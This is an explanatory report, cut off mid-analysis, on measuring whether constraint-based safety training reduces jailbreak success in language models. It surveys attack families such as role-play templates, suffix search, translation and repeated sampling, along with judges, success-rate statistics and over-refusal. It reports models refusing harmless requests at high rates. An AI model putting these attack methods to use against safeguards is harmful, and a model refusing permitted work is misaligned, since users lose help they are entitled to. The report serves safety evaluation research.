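# Whether constraint-based safety training reduces jailbreak success across language models

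## What constraint-based safety training and jailbreak success mean

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, including requests for help with fraud or weapons. Users have looked for ways around these refusals since ChatGPT's release. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. Constraint-based safety training is a loose name for methods that hold a model to a stated limit while it learns. The limit may be a cap on the average harmfulness of its answers, a set of written rules, or a restriction on how its tokens, internal states or answers may change. Experiments can test whether such training makes jailbreaks fail more often, but understanding those experiments requires some knowledge of how developers make chat models.

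### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build one. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns from an enormous body of text for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately, including misinformation and toxicity.

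Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token. Preference training then uses comparisons, where a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate reward model on the comparisons and then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from the reference model, the version that entered this stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

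Models can learn to refuse during supervised fine-tuning or DPO. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) followed an open recipe called Tülu 3, which includes safety examples from three public collections in supervised fine-tuning. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that was also taught to refuse through DPO. In each safety pair, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected answer is the fine-tuned model's actual reply. The developers considered using refusals written by people, but chose to have the model generate its own with a suitable instruction.

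A refusal is an output like any other, which training has made likely for certain inputs. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety training can be shallow, changing the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of its answer.

### Jailbreaks, judges and success rates

Suppose a publisher trains a chatbot never to give away the endings of its detective novels. A reader asks who the murderer is and the chatbot declines, but it answers when the reader puts the same question inside a role-play. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) calls the plain question the seed prompt and the disguised one the attack prompt. The forbidden content is the same in both, so a difference in the chatbot's behaviour suggests that the disguise caused it. If the reader tries one attack prompt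 for each of 200 novels and learns 80 endings, the attack success rate (ASR) is 40%.

A judge, which may be a person, a keyword rule or another language model, decides which of the 200 answers count as successes. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) sorted responses into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases without grading accuracy, so if the chatbot, in character, confidently named the wrong suspect, that would count as a success. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, instead defines success as fulfilling the intent of the original request, which a wrong name arguably does not do. Maple and colleagues found three thresholds in use across published work: the model does not explicitly refuse, it makes a substantive attempt, or it delivers what was requested. They give this lack of a standard as one reason they could not reproduce some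 published success rates.

A low ASR is also cheap to obtain, since a chatbot that declines every question has an ASR of zero. For this reason careful studies report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, next to it. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, did so for eight open models. GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe help on only 0.4% of translated harmful requests, but it also refused 31.8% of harmless requests built from the same sentence frames. (The second figure may be too high. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.)

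### The families of attack

Attacks differ in what the attacker can change and how much access the attacker has. A black-box attacker can only send text and read replies, while a white-box attacker also has the weights. Six families cover most of the experiments:

- Hand-written templates. A person writes a frame, such as a role or a fictional setting, into which almost any request fits. One public set that Chang and colleagues used combines 300 harmful requests with 91 such templates.
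- Automated suffix search. A program appends a string of tokens to the request and keeps altering it to make a compliant answer more likely. This usually needs the weights, though an attacker can try a string found on one model against another.
- Rewriting by another model. A second language model rephrases the request, often revising it after reading the target's refusals.
- Translation or encoding. The request stays the same but arrives in another language or in a cipher. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave unsafe help on none of 200 requests in English, and on 13.7% of the translated versions that Neuwinger and colleagues tested.
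- Many-turn conversation. The attacker approaches the forbidden subject over several messages.
- Repeated sampling. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the attacker sends the same request again and again. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out that a request with a 1% chance of success on each try succeeds at least once in 392 tries with probability 98%.

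The last item shows why an ASR means little without its attempt budget, the number of tries allowed on each request. It also matters whether the attack is fixed, with all prompts written before anyone tests the defence, or adaptive, with the attacker revising prompts based on the defended model's replies.

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why such different attacks work. The first, competing objectives, is that safety is one of several things a model learns, and a prompt can set it against the others. Role-play, for instance, pits the training to follow instructions against the training to refuse. The second, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers a much wider range of material than safety training does. A model may have learned to read a cipher during pretraining without ever having seen a refusal in it. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the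 prompts they tried against GPT-4 and an early Claude, both 2023 models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many leading models now resist most well-known methods, though attackers keep finding new ones.

### Three senses of "constraint"

"Constraint-based safety training" has no settled definition. Xu and colleagues sort defences into five types by where they act, and none has that name. Researchers use "constraint" in at least three senses. Studies of all three are relevant here, as long as a result for training of one kind is not treated as evidence about another.

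In the narrowest sense, the constraint is a limit on harm in the training objective. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) describes Safe RLHF, the method it builds on, this way. A reward model scores how helpful a response is, a cost model scores how harmful it is, and training seeks the highest reward that keeps the average harm score at or below a fixed threshold. Using an average matters for jailbreaks because a model can satisfy the limit over its training prompts and still give a very harmful answer to a rare one.

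In the second sense, constraints are written rules about what the model may and may not do. Developers turn these rules into a training signal, for example by marking which of two answers breaks a rule. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such rule-level critiques among the common forms of preference data, but notes that the rules never cover everything. The model does not consult the rules unless it is trained to. How closely it follows them depends on the examples that developers derive from them.

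The third sense covers restrictions on the model's behaviour or internals that need neither a harm score nor a rulebook. Training can penalise changes to the probabilities of particular tokens, or hold the network's internal states within a region associated with safe answers. It can also restrict the answers themselves. For example, *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies the constraint that a model should respond to a jailbroken request as it would to the plain one. Its training data pair 100 harmful requests with jailbroken versions. A "teacher" copy of the model receives the plain request and refuses, and a "student" copy receives the jailbroken version and learns to produce the same refusal.

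These boundaries are not sharp. Ordinary RLHF penalizes a model for drifting from its reference model, and under a broad definition this penalty would make nearly all preference training constraint-based. But the penalty only keeps the model near its starting point, whether or not that starting point is safe. It becomes a safety constraint when developers choose what to hold fixed based on how it affects refusals.

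Two other safeguards resemble constraint-based training but do not change the model's weights. One is an instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. The other is a filter, a separate program that screens the model's inputs or outputs. Products such as ChatGPT combine models with components of this kind. These safeguards can be confused with constraint-based training because both can use written rules. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, for example, describes filters that learned from examples generated from a "constitution" of natural-language rules. A drop in jailbreak success caused by these filters is not evidence about training the chat model itself. Methods that steer the choice of tokens only while the model is answering are not constraint-based training either, because they also leave the weights unchanged.

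### The comparison that answers the question

To find out how much the constraint lowers the attack success rate (ASR), researchers train two copies of one base model identically, except that only one training run includes the constraint. They run the same attacks on both copies, with the same attempt budget, and use the same judge to score the replies. The difference in ASR estimates the constraint's effect for that model and those attacks. An adaptive attack produces different prompts for each copy, so "the same attack" then means the same method and budget.

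If the copy of the model without the constraint had no safety training, the comparison measures the effect of safety training in general. To isolate the effect of a harm limit, both copies need the same safety data and the same amount of training, with the limit as the only difference.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a study of the network components that produce refusals, is an example of a matched comparison. It applies three post-training methods to each of three base models, using the same 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety prompts and matched training settings. It excludes methods that generate new data during training, because the data would then differ along with the method.

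"The same base model" has to mean the identical pretrained model. Chang and colleagues gave 150 small models, of one billion parameters each, the same safety training and measured how often each failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Failure rates across prompts correlated at 0.984 between two copies of one pretraining run that differed only in the order of their post-training examples, and at 0.811 between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. About half of the variation in overall failure rate was associated with the choice of pretraining data, about a third with the particular pretraining run and about a fifth with the post-training order, though the margins on all three shares are wide. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that branches of one run refused at different rates after receiving different final stretches of 500 million pretraining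 tokens and then identical post-training.

So two models can differ in jailbreak success even when their safety training is the same. Different companies' models also differ in pretraining, safety data and filters, and the companies disclose little about any of these. For this reason, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how the wording of safety examples affects refusals, relies mainly on base models that the researchers trained themselves. They also tested the official chat versions, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. They could not trace the differences between these models to any particular part of the training.

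Comparing successive versions of one model raises the same difficulty. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, Apertus-8B gave unsafe help on 10.1% of translated harmful requests and the later Apertus-v1.5-8B on 1.9%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. The newer version was more cautious, but the comparison can't separate the effect of safety training from that of any other changes its developers made.

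Testing a single model with and without attacks also doesn't show whether constraint-based training reduces jailbreak success. Maple and colleagues ran this test on eight open models and found that unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. That increase measures the effect of the attacks, but measuring the effect of a constraint requires keeping the attacks the same and changing the training.

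Using one judge for every product removes only part of the problem, because a judge can misread one model's style more often than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. The judge overcounts successes for one system and undercounts them for the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Comparing a model with and without the constraint can have the same problem if the constraint changes how the model words its refusals. However, two copies of one base model will usually write more alike than two rival products, and researchers can check the judge against human labels separately for each copy.

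## How a fall in jailbreak success is measured

Suppose researchers attack two copies of a model and find an attack success rate (ASR) of 40% for the copy without a constraint and 20% for the copy with one. The size of that gap depends on the training, but also on how many tries each request gets, what the judge accepts as a success and how often the judge is wrong. Bad choices here can make effective training look almost useless, or make training that changes only the wording of a model's answers look like a safety gain.

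### Successes per request and successes per attempt

An ASR is usually a share of requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the common definition for an attack that may try each request up to K times:

ASR at K tries = (requests with at least one success in K tries) ÷ (all requests)

The share of single attempts is a different quantity:

Success rate per attempt = (successful attempts) ÷ (all attempts)

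Suppose the reader in the detective-novel example tries five disguised questions for each of the 200 novels, and 100 of the 1,000 attempts work, covering 80 different novels. The ASR is then 40%, and the success rate per attempt is 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues object that the name "attack success rate" suggests the 10%, although papers normally use it to mean the 40%.

Simple probability links the two. If a single try at a request succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

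1 − (1 − p)^K

Now suppose training halves p on every request, from 2% to 1%.

| Tries per request | ASR before training | ASR after training | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% | 48% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 63.4% | 27% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 98.2% | 2% |

The training is the same in every row, but a study that allows one try can report that it halved jailbreak success, while a study that allows 400 can report that it did almost nothing. The number of tries an attacker needs for an even chance of success on a request is a steadier measure, because it doesn't depend on how many tries the researchers allow. Here it rises from 35 before the training to 69 after it. Halving a small p roughly doubles the number of tries needed.

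Because p varies across requests, the formula has to be averaged over them, as Biroli (2026) does in *Escaping Alignment*. Applying it to the average p gives a different answer. For example, if p starts at 2% for every request, one training method might halve it to 1% on all of them, while another might reduce it to zero on half of them and leave the other half at 2%. Both methods lower the single-try ASR from 2% to 1%. At 100 tries, however, the ASR is 63% with the first method and 43% with the second, and at 1,000 tries it is nearly 100% and 50%. A single-try test therefore gives the same result for both methods, even though only the second still protects some requests against an attacker who keeps trying.

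Biroli attacked five open models with random perturbations of each request and found that requests differ in this way. At large budgets, the hardest requests to break determine how quickly the ASR approaches 100%. A formula fitted to attacks of up to 100 perturbations also predicted success at 10,000, so researchers may not always need to run the largest attack to estimate its success rate. The calculation applies only to independent tries. An attack that revises its prompt after each refusal can improve with each try, in which case its success rate follows a different curve.

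### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the problem by analogy with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on standard care. Doctors who conclude that the new treatment is better are using these percentages to estimate survival rates among future patients, and they would also want a statistical test to rule out chance. The trial would not support their conclusion if it had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard care.

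An attack success rate (ASR) estimates the probability that a certain kind of attack, under certain conditions, succeeds against a system. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires the two underlying probabilities to be worth comparing, which rules out comparing the chance of success in one try with the chance in hundreds. Measurement validity requires each ASR to estimate its probability accurately, which depends on the test requests and the judge used to score the responses.

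Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. One attack, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, had an ASR of 89%, while a suffix search had 31%. But the first attack collected 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising one, while the suffix search got a single response at the end. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of the model, with 100 requests and 49 responses per request at each setting. The single-response ASR stayed near 20% at nearly all settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steeply with temperature, the setting that makes word choice more random. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small amount on others, and a small chance on each try can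 be enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

They then sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best reached 88% on the same model and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but plain repetition is clearly a strong baseline. Researchers who test safety training by giving an attack K tries should therefore also send the plain request K times to both copies of the model. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the constraint weakened the attack or only made the model's answers less variable.

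Those same 160 requests also fail on measurement validity, because complying with some of them would harm nobody. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten questions on political campaigning against OpenAI's usage policy and judged that an answer would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. If training teaches a model to refuse harmless questions, and the test set counts answers to them as jailbreaks, the ASR falls and the training looks protective.

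The ranking of attacks can depend on how many responses each attack is allowed. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses each, while a fictional-scenario template succeeded on 32% with one response each. When they allowed both attacks up to five responses per request, the success rate fell to 16% for rewriting and rose to 66% for the template. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a developer choosing the strongest attack to test a defence would have chosen a different one under each set of rules.

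Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a score that takes the number of calls to the model into account. A failed attack scores 0, as usual. A successful one scores

1 − c × (k ÷ N)²

where k is the number of extra calls it needed, N is the most it was allowed and c sets the size of the penalty. With c at 0.2, a suffix search against Vicuna-7B drops from an ASR of 54% to a discounted score of 45%. The idea suits defences that delay attackers without stopping them, but the penalty is mild. If training pushed every success from the first call to the last, the ASR would stay at 100% and the discounted score would fall only to 80%. A plot of ASR against the number of tries, which Nguyen and colleagues recommend, would make the delay visible without anyone having to choose a value for c.

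### What the judge counts as a success

The main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much measured jailbreak success depends on the judge. They ran eight attacks against three open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests, and assessed the responses with three judges. A keyword rule counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier, a smaller model trained on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, assigned each response a risk score. Qwen3-30B, a general language model, scored the responses using a written rubric.

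| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the least successful under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it gives no help with the request. In other cases it is harder to say which judge was right, because nobody checked the rubric judge against human labels. The researchers ran the full experiment once and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant, though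 a gap of 93 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of judge also limits how far the measured success rate can fall. If translation attacks have a 2.7% success rate under the rubric before training, training can lower it by at most 2.7 percentage points. If the rate is 96% under the keyword rule, a model can lower it sharply just by opening its useless translations with an apology.

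The rubric comes from StrongREJECT, a benchmark whose designers wanted to stop counting "empty" jailbreaks, in which the model does not refuse but provides nothing useful. The judge answers three questions about a response. Did the model refuse (r = 1) or not (r = 0)? How specific is the answer, on a scale s from 1 to 5? How convincing is it, on a scale c from 1 to 5? The score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

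The subtraction and division rescale the sum of the two ratings to run from 0 to 1. A refusal always scores 0. An answer with a specificity of 3 and a convincingness of 4 scores 5 ÷ 8, or 0.625. According to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), the designers chose these two qualities because they best predicted the designers' own scores for responses. Under its instructions, the judge must also treat an answer with no relevant or specific content as a refusal, so a back-translation scores 0.

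The rubric does not measure whether the answer is correct, so a confident, detailed falsehood can score highly. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the judge saw only the prompt and the final answer. A model that revealed the forbidden content while reasoning and then refused would have scored 0. Researchers also need a threshold to turn the score into an ASR. Nguyen and colleagues used 0.5, as did Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026). Their paper, *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, notes that the original rubric does not define a threshold.

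Davis and colleagues also found that judge models given the same instructions produce very different results. With a plain yes-or-no question, one suffix-search attack had an ASR of 6% when a Qwen model judged it and 88% when a Gemma model did. Each judge model also took part in the attack it was scoring, so the gap partly reflects differences in the attacks. The rubric did not fix the problem when small models applied it. Plain refusals, which should score 0, averaged about 0.3 across three judge models. Davis and colleagues' method asks a model to guess the request from the response alone and then checks whether the guess matches. It narrowed the gap for that attack from 82 points to 12, but missed many real jailbreaks.

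### How judge errors distort a fall

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. If each request gets one try, the measured ASR will on average be

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

A judge with a true positive rate of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.10 would understate a fall in the true jailbreak success rate from 40% to 20%. Before training, it would catch 34 of the 40 real successes in every 100 attacks and wrongly count 6 of the 60 failures as successes, for an observed rate of 40%. After training, it would catch 17 of the 20 real successes and wrongly count 8 of the 80 failures, for an observed rate of 25%. Because the errors cancel only in the first measurement, a true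 relative fall of 50% would be measured as 37.5%.

As long as the judge's error rates stay the same for both copies of the model, the observed fall in percentage points equals the true fall multiplied by (TPR − FPR). Here that factor is 0.75, which turns 20 points into 15. A judge with steady errors can therefore shrink a fall, but it cannot invent one. Researchers who know both error rates can also undo the distortion:

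true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges' verdicts with human labels for 596 responses, of which somewhat under half were harmful. A widely used classifier from the HarmBench benchmark had a TPR of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, meaning that 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. These figures imply an FPR of about 0.16. With such a judge, a true fall in jailbreak success from 40% to 20% would appear as a fall from 49% to 32%. Three small general-purpose models used as judges seldom flagged harmless responses but missed many harmful ones, with TPRs ranging from 0.65 down to 0.06. At a TPR of 0.06, a true fall of 20 points would appear as a fall of about one point. Gao did not tune the instructions for these models, and better instructions might have helped.

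Gao suggests multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision to remove false positives. This is reasonable for a single figure but misleading when comparing results before and after training, because precision drops as real successes become rarer and false positives make up more of the total. Applying the fixed 0.835 to 49% and 32% gives roughly 40% and 27%, which still understates the fall by about a third. The formula with both error rates recovers 40% and 20%.

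A more serious problem arises when training changes how the model writes in a way that changes the judge's error rates. Safety training often teaches a model to open with an apology or a warning. If the model then gives the forbidden help, a judge that reacts to the opening will record a refusal. Gao tested this by adding one refusal sentence in front of harmful responses that the judges had correctly flagged. The three general-purpose judges changed their verdict in 39% to 88% of cases, compared with only 0.4% for the HarmBench classifier. If training added such a sentence to every harmful answer and changed nothing else, a 39% flip rate would lower a TPR of 0.85 to about 0.52. An unchanged true rate of 40% would then read as 27%, a false fall of 13 points.

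The style of a model's answers can also hide a real improvement. *Narration-of-Thought*, a 2026 study of ethical reasoning in language models, used a small model to classify answers to 100 unsafe prompts as refusals, hedges or engagement. The study reports that Anthropic's models often pointed users to support services without plainly refusing, and that the classifier counted these answers as engagement even though they did not comply. Training that replaced blunt refusals with such referrals could appear to raise jailbreak success.

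A study of safety training needs human labels for some of the responses its automatic judge rated safe, because successful jailbreaks that the judge misses can produce a false fall in the success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels, on responses from four open models under five attacks, and found the judges little better than chance. They would look better in everyday use, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already rated harmful, which left out easy refusals. Such a sample is good for finding false alarms, but it cannot show how many successful jailbreaks were missed by the judge that selected the responses.

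Repeated tries make false alarms worse, since one wrong verdict is enough to count the whole request as broken. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1% would report an ASR of about 39.5% after 50 tries per request even if no attack ever succeeded. Now go back to the training that halves p from 2% to 1% with 100 tries per request. A judge with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of only 0.01 would turn the true fall from 87% to 63% into a fall from 93% to 84%. (Both calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent, whereas real judges may stumble over the same request again and again.)

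Experiments support this. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that may sample up to 10,000 varied responses per request had the highest ASR on one model, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B 50 undisguised requests, 100 times each. On a single try, none had succeeded according to any of the three judges. With 100 tries, the keyword rule counted all 50 requests as successful, the classifier 80% and the rubric 50%, though some of the responses they counted were incoherent. One researcher's informal reading put the figure near 42%, which suggests that repetition did break through a model that had looked safe, but less than half as often as the keyword rule indicated.

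### Why over-refusal belongs beside the success rate

Even with a perfect judge and a fair budget, an ASR can fall because the model refuses more of everything. Suppose a model with a single-try ASR of 40% learns to refuse half of all requests at random. Its ASR falls to 20%, the same fall as in the earlier examples, though the model has learned nothing about harm. The change shows up in the over-refusal rate, which rises by about 50 percentage points.

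Everyday questions are a weak test of over-refusal because even a very cautious model will usually answer them, so benchmarks use harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest has 250 of them, all written by hand. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes how XSTest pairs safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill a process" on a computer, with unsafe prompts that share an alarming word. A model should answer the safe prompt and refuse the unsafe one. If it refuses both, it may be reacting to the word "kill" rather than to the meaning. OR-Bench is larger, with 80,000 harmless but toxic-looking prompts in ten categories, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026).

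A model can have low rates of both unsafe answers and over-refusal. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with toxic ones (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of toxic ones. Airavata-7B did poorly on both measures, refusing 40.7% of harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones. These models came from different developers, and the toxic prompts were not jailbreaks, so the lack of correlation does not show that a developer can lower one model's ASR without raising its over-refusal.

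Over-refusal also needs its own judge. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* points out that a harm classifier will label the refusal of a harmless question "safe", which is correct but doesn't show that the model refused unnecessarily. When the paper tested such a classifier on its fine-tuned models, the classifier usually reported less over-refusal than a search for refusal phrases did. But a phrase search works poorly on base models, which do not refuse in standard phrases, and it needs a list of phrases for each language. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* had to build French and German lists for OR-Bench from the models' own refusals, because the original detector handles only English.

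Small differences in over-refusal deserve some suspicion when refusals are detected by their wording. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each response with a set of standard refusals. On the same 913 prompts from OR-Bench's hard set, it reports over-refusal of 1.33% for Mistral-7B and 1.86% for a safety-trained system, a difference of about five prompts. This method would miss refusals in unusual wording, and a few of those could eliminate the difference or double it.

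## How to tell whether a fall is statistically reliable

Suppose 100 disguised requests, each sent once to two copies of a model, break the copy trained without the safety constraint 40 times and the copy trained with it 28 times. Even with a perfect judge, repeating the experiment with different requests, newly sampled answers or another training run would give somewhat different counts, which could widen or close the 12-point gap. A statistical test estimates how easily chance alone would produce a gap of that size.

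Most papers on jailbreaks have not included a statistical test. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 papers on the safety of language models. Only 10% analysed the attack success rate with any statistical method, even counting accuracy measures such as precision and recall. Even fewer used tests that account for random variation.

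### Where chance enters

Each source of chance needs its own kind of repetition.

| Source of chance | What researchers have to repeat |
|---|---|
| Which requests they chose | The attack, on many requests of the same kind |
| Which answers the model happened to give | The sampling of answers to each request |
| The judge's verdicts | The judging of the same answers, with the same judge and with others |
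| The training seed | The training of both copies |
| The choice of model | The whole comparison, on other base models |

A test set stands in for all the requests an attacker might make. Most published intervals cover only the variation among requests within one set, which researchers can estimate from a single test. They do not cover differences between collections. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that an attack that rewrites requests succeeded against Vicuna, an older open model, on 58% of the requests original to one benchmark and 83% of those the benchmark took from the AdvBench collection. The benchmark has only 100 requests in all, so part of that gap may be chance.

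Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the choice of requests from the sampling of answers. If researchers collect K answers to each of n requests and average the results, the variance of the measured rate is

(V + S ÷ K) ÷ n

V is the variance in the chance of success across requests, and S is the average variance of a single answer to a given request. In Miller's example, where the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, using two answers per request instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and using four cuts it by half. Because more answers don't reduce V, they can't cut the total by more than two thirds, and any further reduction requires more requests.

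In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 undisguised harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received different labels (refusal, partial help or compliance) across the 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, a single answer matched the verdict from many samples 90.3% of the time. An ASR varies less than single answers do, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel over hundreds of requests.

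Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise. The model then always gives its most likely answer, so a 60% chance of success becomes a certain success and a 40% chance becomes a certain failure. In Miller's simplified example, this triples the variance between requests. It also changes the behaviour being tested.

Some attacks are themselves random, so their results vary from run to run. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), which adjusts a model's weights to strengthen its refusals, ran a suffix-search attack five times on each of six models. The share of safe answers had a standard deviation of up to 4.8 percentage points across runs. With that much variation, two runs against an unchanged model would differ by 5 points or more almost half the time. The paper's main results come from single runs, but its reported gains were much larger than this variation.

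A language model acting as judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Larsen traced at least 9 of one model's 81 label changes at temperature zero to the judge alone. Switching judges can affect the results more. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models score 141 answers from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges, overall or on particular answers and instructions, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. Adding requests does not reduce the overall difference in strictness between judges, so a confidence interval that ignores it becomes more misleading as the test grows. Much of that difference cancels out when calculating a fall if the same judge scores both copies of the model.

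Varying the training seed takes a lot of compute, and many studies train each copy only once. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small open models five times on the same ordinary instruction data, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73% of 440 unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Random sampling of answers contributed to that gap, and results from safety training may vary by a different amount. Still, a study with one trained copy on each side of the comparison cannot rule out that a 9-point fall came from the choice of seed.

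### An interval for a single rate

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. The simplest version takes the observed rate p and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

This method works badly near 0% and 100%, and successful safety training tends to bring the ASR close to 0%. With no successes in 100 requests, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which implies certainty that the model can't be jailbroken. With two successes, the interval runs from an impossible −0.7% to 4.7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations with 100 questions that such intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

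The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. The simple interval estimates the noise from the observed rate, and an observed rate of zero suggests no noise at all. Wilson's method goes through the possible true rates instead. It works out how much noise each would produce, and keeps those for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors. A true rate of 3%, for instance, would produce no successes in 100 requests about one time in 20, so zero successes cannot exclude it. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 100 runs from 0% to 3.7%, and for 2 out of 100 from 0.6% to 7.0%.

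Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, chose Wilson intervals for this reason. They tested 100 publicly circulating jailbreak prompts on six open models, and four of the models refused every one. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results. One attack failed on all 313 prompts, so every new sample also contained only failures, and the reported interval was 0.00 to 0.00. Wilson's formula gives 0% to 1.2% for the same result.

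The Wilson interval applies only to yes-or-no outcomes. *SteeringFrames* (2026), a study of images that steer multimodal models, uses it for success rates on 100 prompts and a bootstrap for graded scores on 313.

### Comparing the same requests

For the opening example, the Wilson intervals are 31% to 50% before training and 20% to 37% after. They overlap, and a standard unpaired test, which treats the two sets of results as if they came from unrelated requests, gives a p-value of about 0.07. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if training had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05.)

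But both copies faced the same 100 requests, so researchers can also look at what happened to each one:

| | Success after | Failure after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success before | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Failure before | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

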